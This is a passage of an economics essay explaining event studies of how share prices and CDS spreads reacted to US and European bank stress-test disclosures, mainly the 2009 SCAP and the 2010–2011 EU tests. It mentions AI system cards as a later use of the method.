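# Did bank stress-test disclosures tell markets anything new? The event-study evidence and its use for AI test disclosures

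## What a stress test discloses and how an event study measures news

A bank stress test is a supervisor's projection of how much a bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession, and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the money a bank's owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. US supervisors first published results for individual banks in 2009, and European supervisors followed in 2010. Both hoped to help investors tell sound banks from weak ones. Economists have since studied whether investors learned anything, mostly through event studies, which measure how much a price moves around an announcement beyond what the wider market would explain. AI developers now publish their own test results in reports called system cards, and the banking studies are a precedent for measuring how much readers learn from such reports.

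### From a recession on paper to a capital ratio

Supervisors begin by writing a scenario. For its June 2026 test the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that US unemployment would climb 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent while house prices fell 30 percent and share prices 58 percent. It then projected what each of 32 large banks would earn and lose through early 2028. Losses came to nearly $708 billion, enough to take the banks' combined capital ratio from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, against a regulatory minimum of 4.5 percent. A capital ratio is a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. (These figures use common equity tier 1, or CET1, a strict definition of capital that consists mostly of common shares and retained profits.)

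The European Banking Authority (EBA) has coordinated similar EU-wide tests since 2011. Its 2025 scenario, which it stresses is not a forecast, had EU output shrinking 6.3 percent by 2027. The EBA (2025) reported that 64 banks would together lose €547 billion in this scenario, and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall by 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points) but stay above 12 percent.

A hypothetical bank, Northfield, has $16 billion of capital and $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 8 percent. In the stress scenario, it earns $16 billion before losses and loses $30 billion on loans and trading. Its capital falls by $14 billion to $2 billion, and its ratio falls to 1 percent. If the supervisor requires 4 percent even under stress, Northfield needs $8 billion. It therefore has a capital gap of $6 billion and must raise that much new capital.

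Stress tests have differed in who makes the projections. In the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), the 2009 test of the 19 largest US bank holding companies, banks made the first estimates, and supervisors then challenged and replaced them (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*). The Federal Reserve now runs its own models on data from the banks (Federal Reserve, 2026). EU banks still produce many of their own projections under a common method, though in 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) imposed fixed formulas for interest income.

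From 2013 to 2019 the Federal Reserve released its stress-test results in two parts about a week apart, and several studies depend on that split. The Dodd-Frank Act stress test (DFAST) came out first. According to Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, it gave every bank's projected revenue, losses by type, and starting, lowest and final capital ratios. DFAST assumed that each bank would keep its dividends at recent levels and buy back no shares, and it had no direct supervisory consequence. The Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR) followed, using the same recession and projected income but each bank's own plans for dividends and buybacks. If the Federal Reserve objected to a plan, because the ratios fell too low or the bank's planning process was poor, the bank could pay out only what the Federal Reserve approved.

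US releases describe the models only in outline. *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (Flannery, 2019) noted that the Federal Reserve had strongly resisted publishing its equations and parameters. The Fed proposed to disclose more in October 2025 and was still reviewing comments in June 2026. Meanwhile, it has frozen until 2027 the capital requirements that normally depend on the results, so the 2026 results changed no bank's requirement.

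| Release | Date | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| SCAP | 7 May 2009 | Losses and capital gap for each of 19 banks |
| CCAR 2011 | March 2011 | A description of the exercise, with no results for single banks |
| CCAR 2012 | March 2012 | First CCAR results for single banks |
| DFAST and CCAR, 2013–2015 | March each year | Two releases a year; CCAR now named the banks whose plans drew objections |
| DFAST and CCAR, 2016–2019 | June each year | As before; in 2019, on 21 and 27 June |
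| EU-wide test 2010 | 23 July 2010 | Results for 91 banks |
| EU-wide test 2011 | July 2011 | First test under the EBA |
| EU-wide tests 2014, 2016 and 2018 | October 2014, July 2016, November 2018 | Detailed figures for each bank |
| EU-wide test 2021 | July 2021 | 50 banks, a year late because of the pandemic |
| EU-wide tests 2023 and 2025 | July 2023, August 2025 | Detailed figures for each bank; 64 banks in 2025 |

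European supervisors also attach consequences to the results, but these are less visible on the day of disclosure. *The EU-wide stress test* (Gyntelberg, Passaro and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors use the results as one input when they later decide how much capital each bank should hold.

### Why investors might need a supervisor's help

Most of what a bank owns is loans, and outsiders cannot read the borrowers' files or easily see how conservatively the bank books its losses. Ordinary bank examinations do not help outsiders, because examiners take banks one at a time, look mainly at their present condition and keep the findings confidential. In the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), supervisors examined all 19 banks at once on the same assumptions, estimated their future losses and published the results.

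Researchers disagree about how opaque banks are. Donald Morgan found in 2002 that bond raters disagree more about banks than about other firms, but Mark Flannery and two co-authors found in 2004 that bank earnings are smoother and easier to predict than those of comparable firms. Peristiani and colleagues, who cite both findings, framed the dispute so that prices could help settle it. If banks are opaque, a stress test should surprise investors both about which banks are short of capital and about how short they are, whereas if banks are transparent, it should surprise them about neither. In an intermediate case, investors already know which banks are weak but not how much capital they lack.

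### The event study, step by step

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account of the event-study method. The method assumes that rational investors trade on news immediately, so a firm's share prices over a few days reflect an event's effect on its value.

The economist first fixes the event date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines it as the day the market first learns the news, and advises keeping the event window around it as short as possible, since each extra day adds price moves with other causes. But the window has to cover leaks and late trading. Peristiani and colleagues used 6 to 8 May 2009 because the SCAP results appeared at 5 p.m. on 7 May, after the stock market closed. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) used a single night, from the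 close before the usual 4:30 p.m. release to the next morning's opening price.

Next, the economist estimates what the stock would have done anyway. This takes an earlier stretch of daily returns, the estimation window, and a regression that goes by the name of the market model:

R = a + bRm + e

R is the bank's return on a given day and Rm is the market's. The slope b measures how strongly the stock moves with the market, a is the stock's average drift, and e is the remainder. MacKinlay gives the example of an estimation window covering the 120 trading days just before the event. That window is awkward for banks in 2009 because it falls in the middle of a financial crisis. Peristiani and colleagues used July 2006 through June 2007 instead. Flannery and colleagues used the 120 days before each release, and for SCAP they also tried the 120 days after it.

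Suppose the regression for Northfield gives a = 0.02 percent and b = 1.3, and e has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent a day. The supervisor announces the $6 billion gap after the market closes on day 0. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return the model predicts.

| Day | Market return (%) | Normal return (%) | Actual return (%) | Abnormal return (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
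| −1 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.40 | −0.27 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.28 | −1.50 | −0.22 |
| +1 | +2.00 | +2.62 | +7.62 | +5.00 |

The sum over the window, +4.51 percent, is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. To judge whether chance could have produced it, the economist divides it by its standard deviation, which over three days is 1.5 × √3, or 2.60 percent. The ratio is 1.74, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance at the 5 percent level, so the three-day CAR is not statistically significant even though the move looks obvious in the table. The ratio for day +1 alone is 3.33. The three-day ratio is lower because the other two days add noise without adding any news.

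MacKinlay warns that tests on one event are unlikely to be useful, and the remedy is to average over many. If 18 banks all had Northfield's CAR and their abnormal returns were independent, the ratio would rise to about 7.4. Averaging helps less with stress tests because all 18 banks get their results at the same moment, and bank stocks share movements that a general market index does not remove. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two banks' abnormal returns, the ratio would be about 3.0. MacKinlay calls this problem clustering. One way around it is to treat the banks as a single portfolio and compare its return with the portfolio's own past variation, which already reflects the correlation. Peristiani and colleagues worked largely with portfolios for this reason.

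### Creditors and shareholders want different things

The same method works for debt, usually through credit default swaps (CDS). A CDS is insurance against a bank's default, and its price, the CDS spread, is a yearly premium in basis points. The economist regresses the daily change in the bank's spread on the change in an index of other firms' spreads and treats the remainder as abnormal. Suppose Northfield's spread normally moves 1.5 basis points for each basis point on the index. If the index falls by 4 over the window, the normal change in Northfield's spread is −6. If the spread falls by 30, the abnormal change is −24 basis points, and insuring $10 million of Northfield's debt costs $24,000 a year less than the index alone would explain.

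A bank's stock price and CDS spread can react differently to the same stress-test news. When a supervisor makes a bank sell new shares, the new capital gives creditors more protection against losses, but existing shareholders own a smaller share of the bank. In *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?*, Durrani, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2022) give this dilution as one reason why shareholders watch the results. Permission to pay larger dividends instead gives shareholders cash and leaves creditors with less protection.

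Economists compare a bank's share price with its credit default swap (CDS) spread to infer what kind of news investors received. A rising stock together with a falling spread suggests that investors now think the bank is safer. A rising stock with no change in the spread looks more like news about payouts, and Guerrieri and Modugno based their study on that contrast. Peristiani and colleagues had applied similar reasoning to 23 to 25 February 2009, when two pieces of news arrived almost together. The Treasury published the terms on which it would put capital into weak banks, and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke indicated to Congress that the test would not be a pretext for nationalising them. The Treasury's terms mainly affected shareholders, because they determined how much value existing shares would lose. Nationalisation threatened bondholders as well, so a fall in CDS spreads would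 suggest that Bernanke's message had reassured investors.

### Why a failing bank's stock can rise

Northfield failed its test, but its stock jumped 5 percent because investors had expected a worse result. The stock price already reflected that expectation, so the release could move it only through the surprise, the difference between the published result and what investors had expected.

Before the release, Northfield's shares were worth $24 billion, and analysts expected a gap of $10 billion. If every dollar of new stock costs existing shareholders 30 cents, because buyers demand a discount, a $10 billion gap would cost them $3 billion, and the share price already reflected that loss. The actual gap of $6 billion costs them $1.8 billion. That is $1.2 billion less than expected, so the stock rises by 5 percent. If analysts had expected a gap of only $2 billion, the same result would have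 lowered the stock by 5 percent.

Something like this probably happened in 2009. The SCAP gaps totaled $75 billion, less than the consensus forecast of $100 to 200 billion. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that this is why the stocks of banks with gaps rose on average.

Nobody records what investors expect, so each study needs a stand-in, and a poor one can hide a real reaction. MacKinlay uses analysts' forecasts in an example about company earnings. Peristiani and colleagues inferred the expected gap from how each bank's stock had moved in late February, reasoning that reassurance about weak banks would most help those that investors already thought weak. For DFAST, Guerrieri and Modugno subtracted the lowest tier 1 ratio (a somewhat broader capital measure than CET1) in the previous year's CCAR from the lowest in the current year's DFAST. For CCAR, they used the gap between that year's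 DFAST and CCAR minimums, which reflects how far planned payouts had grown.

Averaging across announcements can hide the market's reaction to them, as MacKinlay's earnings data show. He sorted 600 announcements by 30 large US companies according to whether earnings beat the forecast, missed it or came within 2.5 percent of it. On the day of the announcement, the abnormal return averaged +0.965 percent for the 189 pieces of good news and −0.679 percent for the 238 pieces of bad news, both far larger than chance would explain. It averaged −0.091 percent for the 173 in the middle. The average across all 600 was only 0.008 percent, which on its own would wrongly suggest that investors ignore earnings.

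### Reading a zero, and reading a reaction

The average reaction may be zero because gains at some banks cancel losses at others. Flannery and colleagues raise this objection to the standard method and address it by also measuring the size of each bank's reaction, ignoring its sign. Investors may also have predicted the result, or the news may have reached them before the window opened. In MacKinlay's sample, the good-news stocks had already gained 1.0 percent beyond normal in the 20 days before the announcement, about as much as on the day. Supervisors make an early reaction more likely by releasing material in stages. The SCAP method paper came out on 24 April 2009, two weeks before the results, and according to the EBA's *EU-wide stress test 2025* (2025), the method note for that round was available in November 2024, some nine months before the results.

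Share prices may also show no reaction because investors don't believe the results. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the EBA's predecessor, announced that 7 banks would fall below a tier 1 ratio of 6 percent. CEBS (2010) put the combined ratio under stress at 9.2 percent, down from 10.3, and acknowledged that about €197 billion of government support accounted for 1.2 points of the ratio. The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010) reported that many critics thought the test too easy. An investor who agreed with them had little reason to pay more for shares in a bank that passed.

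A result can also be new and believed but worth little to shareholders. Suppose a test shows that Northfield's shareholders would lose $5 billion less in a catastrophe than they had thought, and they put the chance of that catastrophe at 1 percent. The news is worth $50 million, or 0.2 percent of the bank's market value, which is too small to distinguish from the stock's daily noise of 1.5 percent. Tests of extreme conditions in calm times will often produce news this small, unless dividends or capital requirements depend on the results.

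A reaction that clearly differs from zero may reflect news about the tested bank, the banking industry or the government's plans. To separate the first two, Flannery and colleagues followed between 39 and 53 large banks outside the tests. If the untested banks' stocks also move, and those that usually track the tested banks move most, investors have probably learned something about the industry. News about the government's plans is harder to isolate, because a supervisor that publishes a capital gap also hints at what it will do about it. To look for such news, Flannery and colleagues checked whether the larger untested banks, which were most likely to come under the same rules, reacted more than the smaller ones.

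Sometimes bank stocks move for reasons unrelated to the banks' results. The result of the Brexit referendum came the day after the 2016 DFAST release, and bank stocks moved sharply. Guerrieri and Modugno dropped that year from their DFAST sample because no market model could separate the stress test's effect from the referendum's.

### Informative, credible, accurate

A stress-test release is informative if it changes what investors believe. It is credible if they accept the figures as an honest and competent estimate, and accurate if the figures are close to what the bank would lose in the recession the test assumes. A release can have one of these qualities without the others. Investors may fully trust a result but learn nothing from it because they had already predicted it exactly. They may also trade heavily on a figure that turns out to be wrong.

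An event study measures whether a release was informative. A price reaction is also some evidence that investors believed the figures, because they would have no reason to trade on figures they dismissed. That inference can fail, because a test that everyone considered a whitewash could still raise bank stocks if it persuaded investors that the government would protect the banks whatever their condition.

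Announcement-day prices reveal very little about whether a stress test is accurate. Publishing every detail of a test does not ensure accuracy either, as Flannery shows with the case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two US mortgage giants. The law required their regulator to disclose its stress test in full, so it published the scenarios, equations and parameter estimates in the Federal Register. Changing any of them required a slow round of public notice and comment. The regulator had estimated its default models on mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and was still using them, unrevised, when the government took over both firms in 2008. Scott Frame and colleagues later calculated that regular updates would have exposed the firms' solvency problems nearly two years earlier.

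## Average returns around the 2009 US stress test

The Treasury launched the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) in February 2009 to convince the public that the largest banks could absorb heavy losses even in a very bad recession (Ross, Rhee and Metrick 2015, *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*). Some analysts feared that supervisors would close or nationalize any bank that came up short. Others expected a whitewash in which even weak banks passed. The New York Fed study by Peristiani and colleagues was the first to examine what investors learned from the test. It tracked bank shares from the launch to the results three months later.

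### Four events in three months

The study covers four events, labelled the announcement, the clarification, the methodology and the results. Regulators announced the test on 10 February, on one page of a seven-page fact sheet. The same page introduced the Capital Assistance Program (CAP), under which the Treasury would buy preferred shares, convertible into common stock, from tested banks that could not raise capital privately.

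The government clarified its plans over three days. On 23 February it said it presumed that banks would remain in private hands. On 24 February Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalize a bank "when it just isn't necessary", and when a senator suggested that some banks were too big to fail, he replied "Absolutely". On 25 February the Treasury published the terms of the Capital Assistance Program (CAP), including the price at which its preferred shares would convert into common stock. Shareholders could use that price to work out how much a rescue would dilute their holdings.

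The Federal Reserve published its methods in a 20-page paper on 24 April, and supervisors released the results on the evening of 7 May. Ten of the 19 banks had a capital gap. Bank of America's was $33.9 billion, close to half the total, and PNC's was $0.6 billion. GMAC, the car lender, had the largest gap relative to its assets, at 6.4 percent, but it had no listed shares, which left 18 banks to study, nine with a gap and nine without. Among the nine banks with a gap, it ranged from 0.2 percent of assets at PNC to 1.8 percent at KeyCorp.

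Peristiani and colleagues grouped the 18 banks by their May results and then examined each group's returns at all four events. For comparison, they used the next fifty largest listed banks, which supervisors did not test. They measured abnormal returns against the S&P index of financial companies and averaged them in two ways. An equal-weighted average counts KeyCorp as heavily as Bank of America, while a value-weighted average counts each bank in proportion to its market value. They emphasized only results that held for both averages.

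The table gives both averages, equal-weighted first, in percent over three trading days. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level or better.

| Event | Gap banks | Banks without a gap | Next fifty banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 9–11 February | −1.2 / +1.2 | −1.3 / −0.4 | −4.3* / −1.1 |
| Clarification, 23–25 February | +24.6* / +16.8* | +1.9* / −0.1 | −0.2 / −1.0 |
| Methodology, 23–27 April | −3.9* / +2.4* | +3.2* / +0.5 | −5.4* / −3.0* |
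| Results, 6–8 May | +12.8* / +10.1* | +3.1* / −2.2* | +2.5 / −0.3 |

In the February figures, the nine banks later found to have capital gaps rose by 25 percent on one measure and 17 percent on the other, while the other nine hardly moved. Supervisors had barely begun their examinations. A promise not to nationalize, or a price for rescue capital, matters mainly to a bank that may need rescuing, so investors must already have had a fair idea of which banks those were. The two groups' share prices had begun to diverge around 10 January, a month before anyone announced a stress test.

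The clarification described what the government planned to do and contained no figures about any bank, but it moved share prices more than the results did. The next fifty banks had no comparable assurance, and their shares did not rise.

The other two events before the results had smaller effects on share prices. The announcement gave few details, and shares did not react consistently to it. The methodology paper, however, lowered the shares of the next fifty banks, perhaps because analysts could now apply the supervisors' assumptions to banks outside the test.

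### Why shares in the weak banks rose

The gap banks gained again when the results came out, by 13 percent equal-weighted and 10 percent value-weighted. Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, recalls that this surprised the three economists, who had expected investors to treat a capital shortfall as bad news. They argued that investors had feared a larger one, since the $75 billion total was below the forecasts. On 7 May, the day of the release, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner attributed the low figure to reduced worries about a deeper recession, improved markets, and the capital banks had been adding for months. Investors could see much of that beforehand, so the good news on the day was probably smaller than a comparison with the forecasts suggests.

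The government had also limited the consequences of a capital shortfall. A bank with a shortfall had until November to raise the capital, from private investors if possible and otherwise from the Treasury, and Bernanke had indicated that the results would not be grounds for a takeover. According to Flannery and colleagues, the ten banks with shortfalls and several others raised $100 billion of common equity after the test, and only GMAC used the Treasury's offer.

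This makes it hard to attribute the price gains to disclosure alone. On 8 May investors were trading on both the loss estimates and a promise that every capital shortfall would be covered. The promise was part of the program's design. Bernanke (2009), in a speech titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* four days after the release, described the objective as making sure that the banks had enough capital, which publishing figures cannot do by itself. No supervisor ran the same test without the backstop. If one had published the same shortfalls while undercapitalized banks faced seizure, shares in those nine banks might well have fallen.

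### Separating the gap from the expected gap

If investors rose to good news because they had feared worse, then among banks with the same expected gap, those with larger announced gaps should have done worse. The group averages cannot test this, so Peristiani and colleagues compared the banks one by one. They started from this equation:

May return = a + b × (gap − expected gap), with b negative

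Both returns here are abnormal returns over three days. Their stand-in for the expected gap was the bank's return at the February clarification:

Expected gap = c + d × February return, with d positive

Substituting the second equation into the first gives one that they could estimate:

May return = constant + b × gap − bd × February return

Since b is negative and d is positive, the coefficient on the gap should be negative and the coefficient on the February return positive. To check the stand-in, they also regressed the actual gaps on the February returns. Each extra percentage point of February return went with a gap larger by about 0.04 percent of assets. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 2.73, which is significant at the 5 percent level.

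The next table shows three versions of the main regression, with t-statistics in brackets. The "no-gap marker" equals one for a bank without a gap and zero otherwise. The study's averages imply that its published gap coefficients are per tenth of a percent of assets. The table gives them per full percent.

| Effect on the May return, in points | Gap alone | Gap, February return and no-gap marker | Gap and February return |
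|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, per 1% of assets | +6.1 (1.04) | −6.4 (2.08) | −10.9 (2.47) |
| February return, per point | – | +1.15 (5.70) | +1.06 (6.20) |
| No-gap marker | – | +10.1 (1.28) | – |
| Adjusted R-squared | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Investors had expected large gaps at most of the banks that had them, so relief at those banks offset the bad news. A regression on the gap alone therefore explains almost nothing and gives the gap coefficient the wrong sign, which could be misread as evidence that the results were uninformative. Adding the February return turns the coefficient negative and raises R-squared, the share of the variation in returns that the regression explains, from about zero to 0.62.

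For a bank whose shares gained 25 percent in February, the last column predicts a May return of about 20 percent if its gap was 0.5 percent of assets and 9.5 percent if its gap was 1.5 percent.

The no-gap marker tests whether investors also learned something from the disclosure of which banks had a capital gap. Its coefficient is not significant. From this and the February returns, Peristiani and colleagues concluded that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. They therefore considered banks partly opaque to investors.

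### What creditors made of it

The study used credit default swap (CDS) spreads to separate the effect of Bernanke's reassurance from that of the CAP's terms, since the terms should have mattered mainly to shareholders. At the clarification, the gap banks' spreads fell by 21 to 24 basis points more than an index of financial firms would explain, depending on how the index was weighted, and by 29 to 45 points relative to banks without gaps. The study cites this as a sign that at least part of the February reaction was relief about nationalization. When the results came out in May, the gap banks' spreads fell by another 59 points relative to the others. Creditors and shareholders thus both treated the results as good news for the weaker banks.

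The May result is easier to accept than the interpretation of the February result. More than half of the 45-point difference comes from the banks without gaps, whose spreads rose by 24 points. A promise to spare all the tested banks does not explain why the strong ones should look riskier. The CAP also mattered to creditors. Its conversion price mattered only to shareholders, but Treasury capital absorbs losses before a bank's bonds do, so creditors had good reason to welcome firmer details of the program. The paper acknowledges that a rise in share prices can pull spreads down. The sample was small, with usable contracts for only 15 banks at each event.

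A later re-test did not find the February fall. *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020) used a different set of CDS contracts and found that the gap banks' spreads rose by about 2 basis points at the clarification, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sahin and her coauthors attribute the conflict to the contracts' terms. The New York Fed study used contracts that restrict which bonds a buyer of protection can hand over after a debt restructuring, and they argue that nationalization would have brought no extra loss under the contracts in the re-test. If the February result depends on a contract clause, it is weak evidence about what reassured investors. The re-test did find the fall in spreads at the results. Every bank's spread fell, by 82 basis points on average, but with so few banks, only the 55-point fall for those without gaps was statistically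 significant.

### What else the February return could measure

The regression depends on the February return measuring the expected gap, but that return could also measure how strongly a bank's shares react to good news of any kind. Suppose two banks each have assets worth $100 billion, and the market values one bank's shares at $2 billion and the other's at $10 billion. News that adds $1 billion to the value of each bank's assets, all of it going to shareholders, would raise the first stock by 50 percent and the second by 10 percent. Good news in February and again in May would therefore raise the first stock more both times, whatever investors expected about capital gaps. This explanation would predict a coefficient close to one on the February return, meaning that banks tended to repeat their February gains in May.

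The choice of estimation period could exaggerate the pattern. Peristiani and colleagues estimated each stock's sensitivity to the financial index from pre-crisis data. If a weak bank's sensitivity had since risen from 1 to 2, a 10 percent rise in the index would add 10 percentage points of false abnormal return, and the same would happen in any other window in which financial stocks rose. Sahin and colleagues found that the tested banks' sensitivity to the S&P 500 did rise in this period, averaging 1.79 before the test's announcement and increasing by 0.95 afterwards.

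The study's estimates allow a rough check of the February return as a measure of expectations. Dividing the two coefficients in the last column (1.06 by 10.9) implies that each point of February return corresponded to an expected gap of about 0.1 percent of assets. The actual gaps rose by only 0.04 percent per point. Either investors expected gaps more than twice as large as those announced, which is possible given forecasts of up to $200 billion, or the February return reflects something besides expectations. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Analysts' forecasts of each bank's gap would have been a more direct measure. The paper mentions that option but uses the market-based one.

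Whatever the February return measures, banks with larger gaps still did worse in May than others with similar February returns, which should not have happened if investors had already known the figures. But only nine banks had a gap above zero, so a single stock can noticeably change the estimate. In the bank-by-bank returns that Sahin and colleagues report, Fifth Third gained 57 percent around the results with a gap of 0.9 percent of assets, while KeyCorp, with the largest gap among the listed banks, fell 1 percent. With the no-gap marker included, the gap coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level.

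The marker's coefficient of 10 points has a standard error of about 8, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 27 for having no gap. That range is far too wide to show that the split contained no news. The February returns are much better evidence that investors already knew which banks had gaps, because the two groups' prices had diverged before supervisors identified them.

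Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) later published the study in a journal as *The Information Value of the Stress Test*. Its abstract reports the same findings on which banks had gaps and their size, and the study used the same estimation year, according to Sahin and colleagues. The larger claim changed. The 2010 version suggested that the test may have helped quell the panic. Morgan went further in 2011, writing that the test had quelled the panic if the panic was really about missing information. The 2014 abstract says only that the findings are consistent with the view that the tests produced valuable information, which is as much as returns over a few days can support.

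### Which months count as normal

An estimation period usually determines how large a move must be to count as unusual, as well as each stock's sensitivity to the market. By the standards of 2006, almost any week in the spring of 2009 was unusual. In the methodology event, the value-weighted return of all 18 banks was 1.36 percent over three days, which Peristiani and colleagues called significant at the 1 percent level. That requires the portfolio's three-day standard deviation to be no more than about half a percentage point. Yet Flannery and colleagues estimate that in the months before the results, a tested bank's three-day abnormal return averaged 6.5 percent in absolute value. Averaging 18 banks would cut such noise by a factor of about four if they moved independently, but they did not. Tests that find significance too easily would also explain how the banks without gaps could show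 both a significant gain and a significant loss in the same three days of May.

Flannery and colleagues took their benchmark from the turbulent months before the release, November 2008 to April 2009. They used a three-factor model, which removes price moves shared by the whole market, by small companies, and by stocks with low prices relative to book value. Against this benchmark, the tested banks gained an average of 2.4 percent around the results, which is not statistically significant. The average size of the move, ignoring its sign, was 9.5 percent, which is not significantly larger than the 6.5 percent of the benchmark months. When they instead used the 120 trading days after the release as the benchmark, the average gain was 3.3 percent and the average size was 9.4 percent, compared with 2.7 percent in that calmer period. Both results became highly significant because the new benchmark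 period was less noisy, while the estimated moves hardly changed.

Both benchmarks are flawed. A test of whether the results moved prices more than usual should use the volatility of the time, which favors the earlier months. But those months include the announcement and the clarification, so some of their volatility was itself a reaction to the stress test. The later months are calmer, perhaps partly because the test had settled investors' doubts, so using them makes a move in early May look more exceptional than it was.

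The statistical test matters as much as the benchmark. Sahin and colleagues corrected for clustering, because the results came out for all the banks at once, and for the extra volatility an event can bring. They measured returns against the S&P 500 and estimated normal behavior from roughly the year before each event. The gap banks gained 32 percent at the clarification, which remained significant after the correction. At the results, the gap banks gained 17 percent and the others 11 percent, but neither gain was significant. In the study's working-paper version, Neretina, Sahin and de Haan (2014) reran the test with the New York Fed study's estimation year and still found no significant effect of the results. This suggests that the correction, rather than the benchmark, is the main reason the two studies differ. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) reported a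 large positive reaction to the 2009 test but did not make this correction.

| Study | Period used for normal behavior | Returns measured against | Tested banks' average return at the results (%) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peristiani and colleagues | July 2006 – June 2007 | S&P financial index | +7.9 equal-weighted, +3.4 value-weighted | Yes |
| Flannery and colleagues | November 2008 – April 2009 | Three-factor model | +2.4 | No |
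| Flannery and colleagues | 120 trading days after the release | Three-factor model | +3.3 | Yes |
| Sahin and colleagues | About a year before the release | S&P 500 | +14.3 | No |

The test cannot distinguish the average gain of 14 percent from zero or from 20 percent, so Neretina and colleagues went too far in concluding that the 2009 results had no effect on share prices. The correction shows that average returns cannot settle the question with only one release, which reached 18 closely linked stocks in the middle of a crisis.

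Investors very probably did learn something on 7 May, but CDS spreads and trading volume show it better than the average share return does. Even measured against the turbulent months, Flannery and colleagues found that the tested banks' CDS spreads moved by 17 percent of their level around the results, compared with the usual 8 percent, and that trading in their shares was abnormally heavy. Both differences are significant at the 1 percent level. Some of the trading may have come from banks selling new shares to fill their capital gaps, but that would not explain the move in CDS spreads.

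Investors may have learned something about banks in general. In the same study, the shares of large banks outside the test rose around the results by 8.2 percent on the earlier benchmark (42 banks) and 5.5 percent on the later one (39 banks). Both gains were larger than those of the tested banks, though the difference is not significant. Peristiani and colleagues had instead found that the tested banks outperformed the next fifty by 4 to 5 percentage points. The dates may partly explain the conflicting results. The window in Peristiani and colleagues' study includes 6 May, when regulators confirmed that the results would come out the next day, while the later study's window starts on 7 May. The choice of index also matters. If the results reassured investors about the whole industry, an index of financial companies would have risen too, and subtracting it would have removed much of the test's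 intended effect.

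## Average returns around the European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors published stress-test results for individual banks in July 2010 and again in July 2011, with more than twenty times as much data on each bank the second time. Both releases came during a sovereign debt crisis, when investors doubted that Greece and several other euro countries would repay their bonds, and European banks held a lot of those bonds. Bank shares could therefore move sharply in any week for reasons unrelated to the tests. Studies of the 2011 release disagree even on whether the average reaction was positive or negative.

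### From one page per bank to 3,400 figures

In 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published a one-page summary for each of 91 banks. Ellahie (2012), in *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests*, counts 142 data points, including capital ratios before and after stress and two years of loan losses. The adverse scenario was a shallow recession in which euro-area output shrank by 0.2 percent in 2010 and 0.6 percent in 2011. Banks had to mark down government bonds only in their trading books, which hold assets they intend to sell.

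The European Banking Authority (EBA) ran the 2011 test and released eleven pages and a spreadsheet for each of 90 banks. In *Supervisors as Information Producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) count about 3,400 data points per bank, while Ellahie counts 3,200. The spreadsheet listed each bank's exposure to governments, companies and households by country.

Investors who thought the scenario too mild could use those figures to apply a harsher one. Suppose a bank has €20 billion of capital and €250 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8 percent, and the spreadsheet shows that it holds €10 billion of Greek government bonds. An investor who expects the bonds to lose half their value can subtract €5 billion from the bank's capital and get a ratio of 6 percent, whatever loss the EBA assumed.

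The EBA found that 20 banks would fall below a core tier 1 ratio of 5 percent, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. Only eight fell short once it counted the capital and government support that banks had arranged by April 2011. The scenario put output 4 percentage points below the forecast, according to the EBA's summary report, which the website beSpacific reposted. The scenario also marked down government bonds in trading books and required higher provisions against those in the banking book, where banks keep longer-term holdings.

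Analysts valued the data more than the pass-or-fail results. Ellahie quotes JP Morgan's analysts calling the adverse scenario "relatively mild" and objecting that the markdowns on government bonds would cover only trading books. After the release, analysts at JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley judged the test result "of limited value" but welcomed its "excellent new input data", especially on sovereign risk. Their doubts had some basis, since Allied Irish Banks passed in 2010 and Dexia passed in 2011, and both later needed a bailout.

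### A gain after the 2010 results

CEBS published its results after the market closed on Friday 23 July 2010, so investors could not trade on them until Monday. According to *Short term stock market effects of the disclosure of the second European stress test results* (2012), the tested banks' shares had average abnormal returns of 4.68 percent that Monday and 5.31 percent over the week, although the financial press had questioned the test's credibility. The article also found that investors had been much more pessimistic about the tested banks' sensitivity to risk, so relief may explain the gain.

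Alves, Mendes and Silva (2015), in *Do stress tests matter?*, found a similar average for 2010 of 4.37 percent over six trading days starting on the event day, which was significant at the 1 percent level.

But Cardinali and Nordmark (2011), in *How informative are bank stress tests?*, a master's thesis at Lund University, found only a small and insignificant reaction to the same results. They used windows of 3, 11 or 21 days centered on the release, which add noise and include days before anyone had seen the results. In 2010 bank shares moved the opposite way on those earlier days. Gauer (2023), in *Informational Value and Abnormal Stock Returns*, a doctoral thesis that re-estimated the European rounds with one consistent method, found that bank shares lost about 1 percent relative to normal returns in the three days up to the close on release day, then more than recovered the loss.

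### Petrella and Resti on the 2011 results

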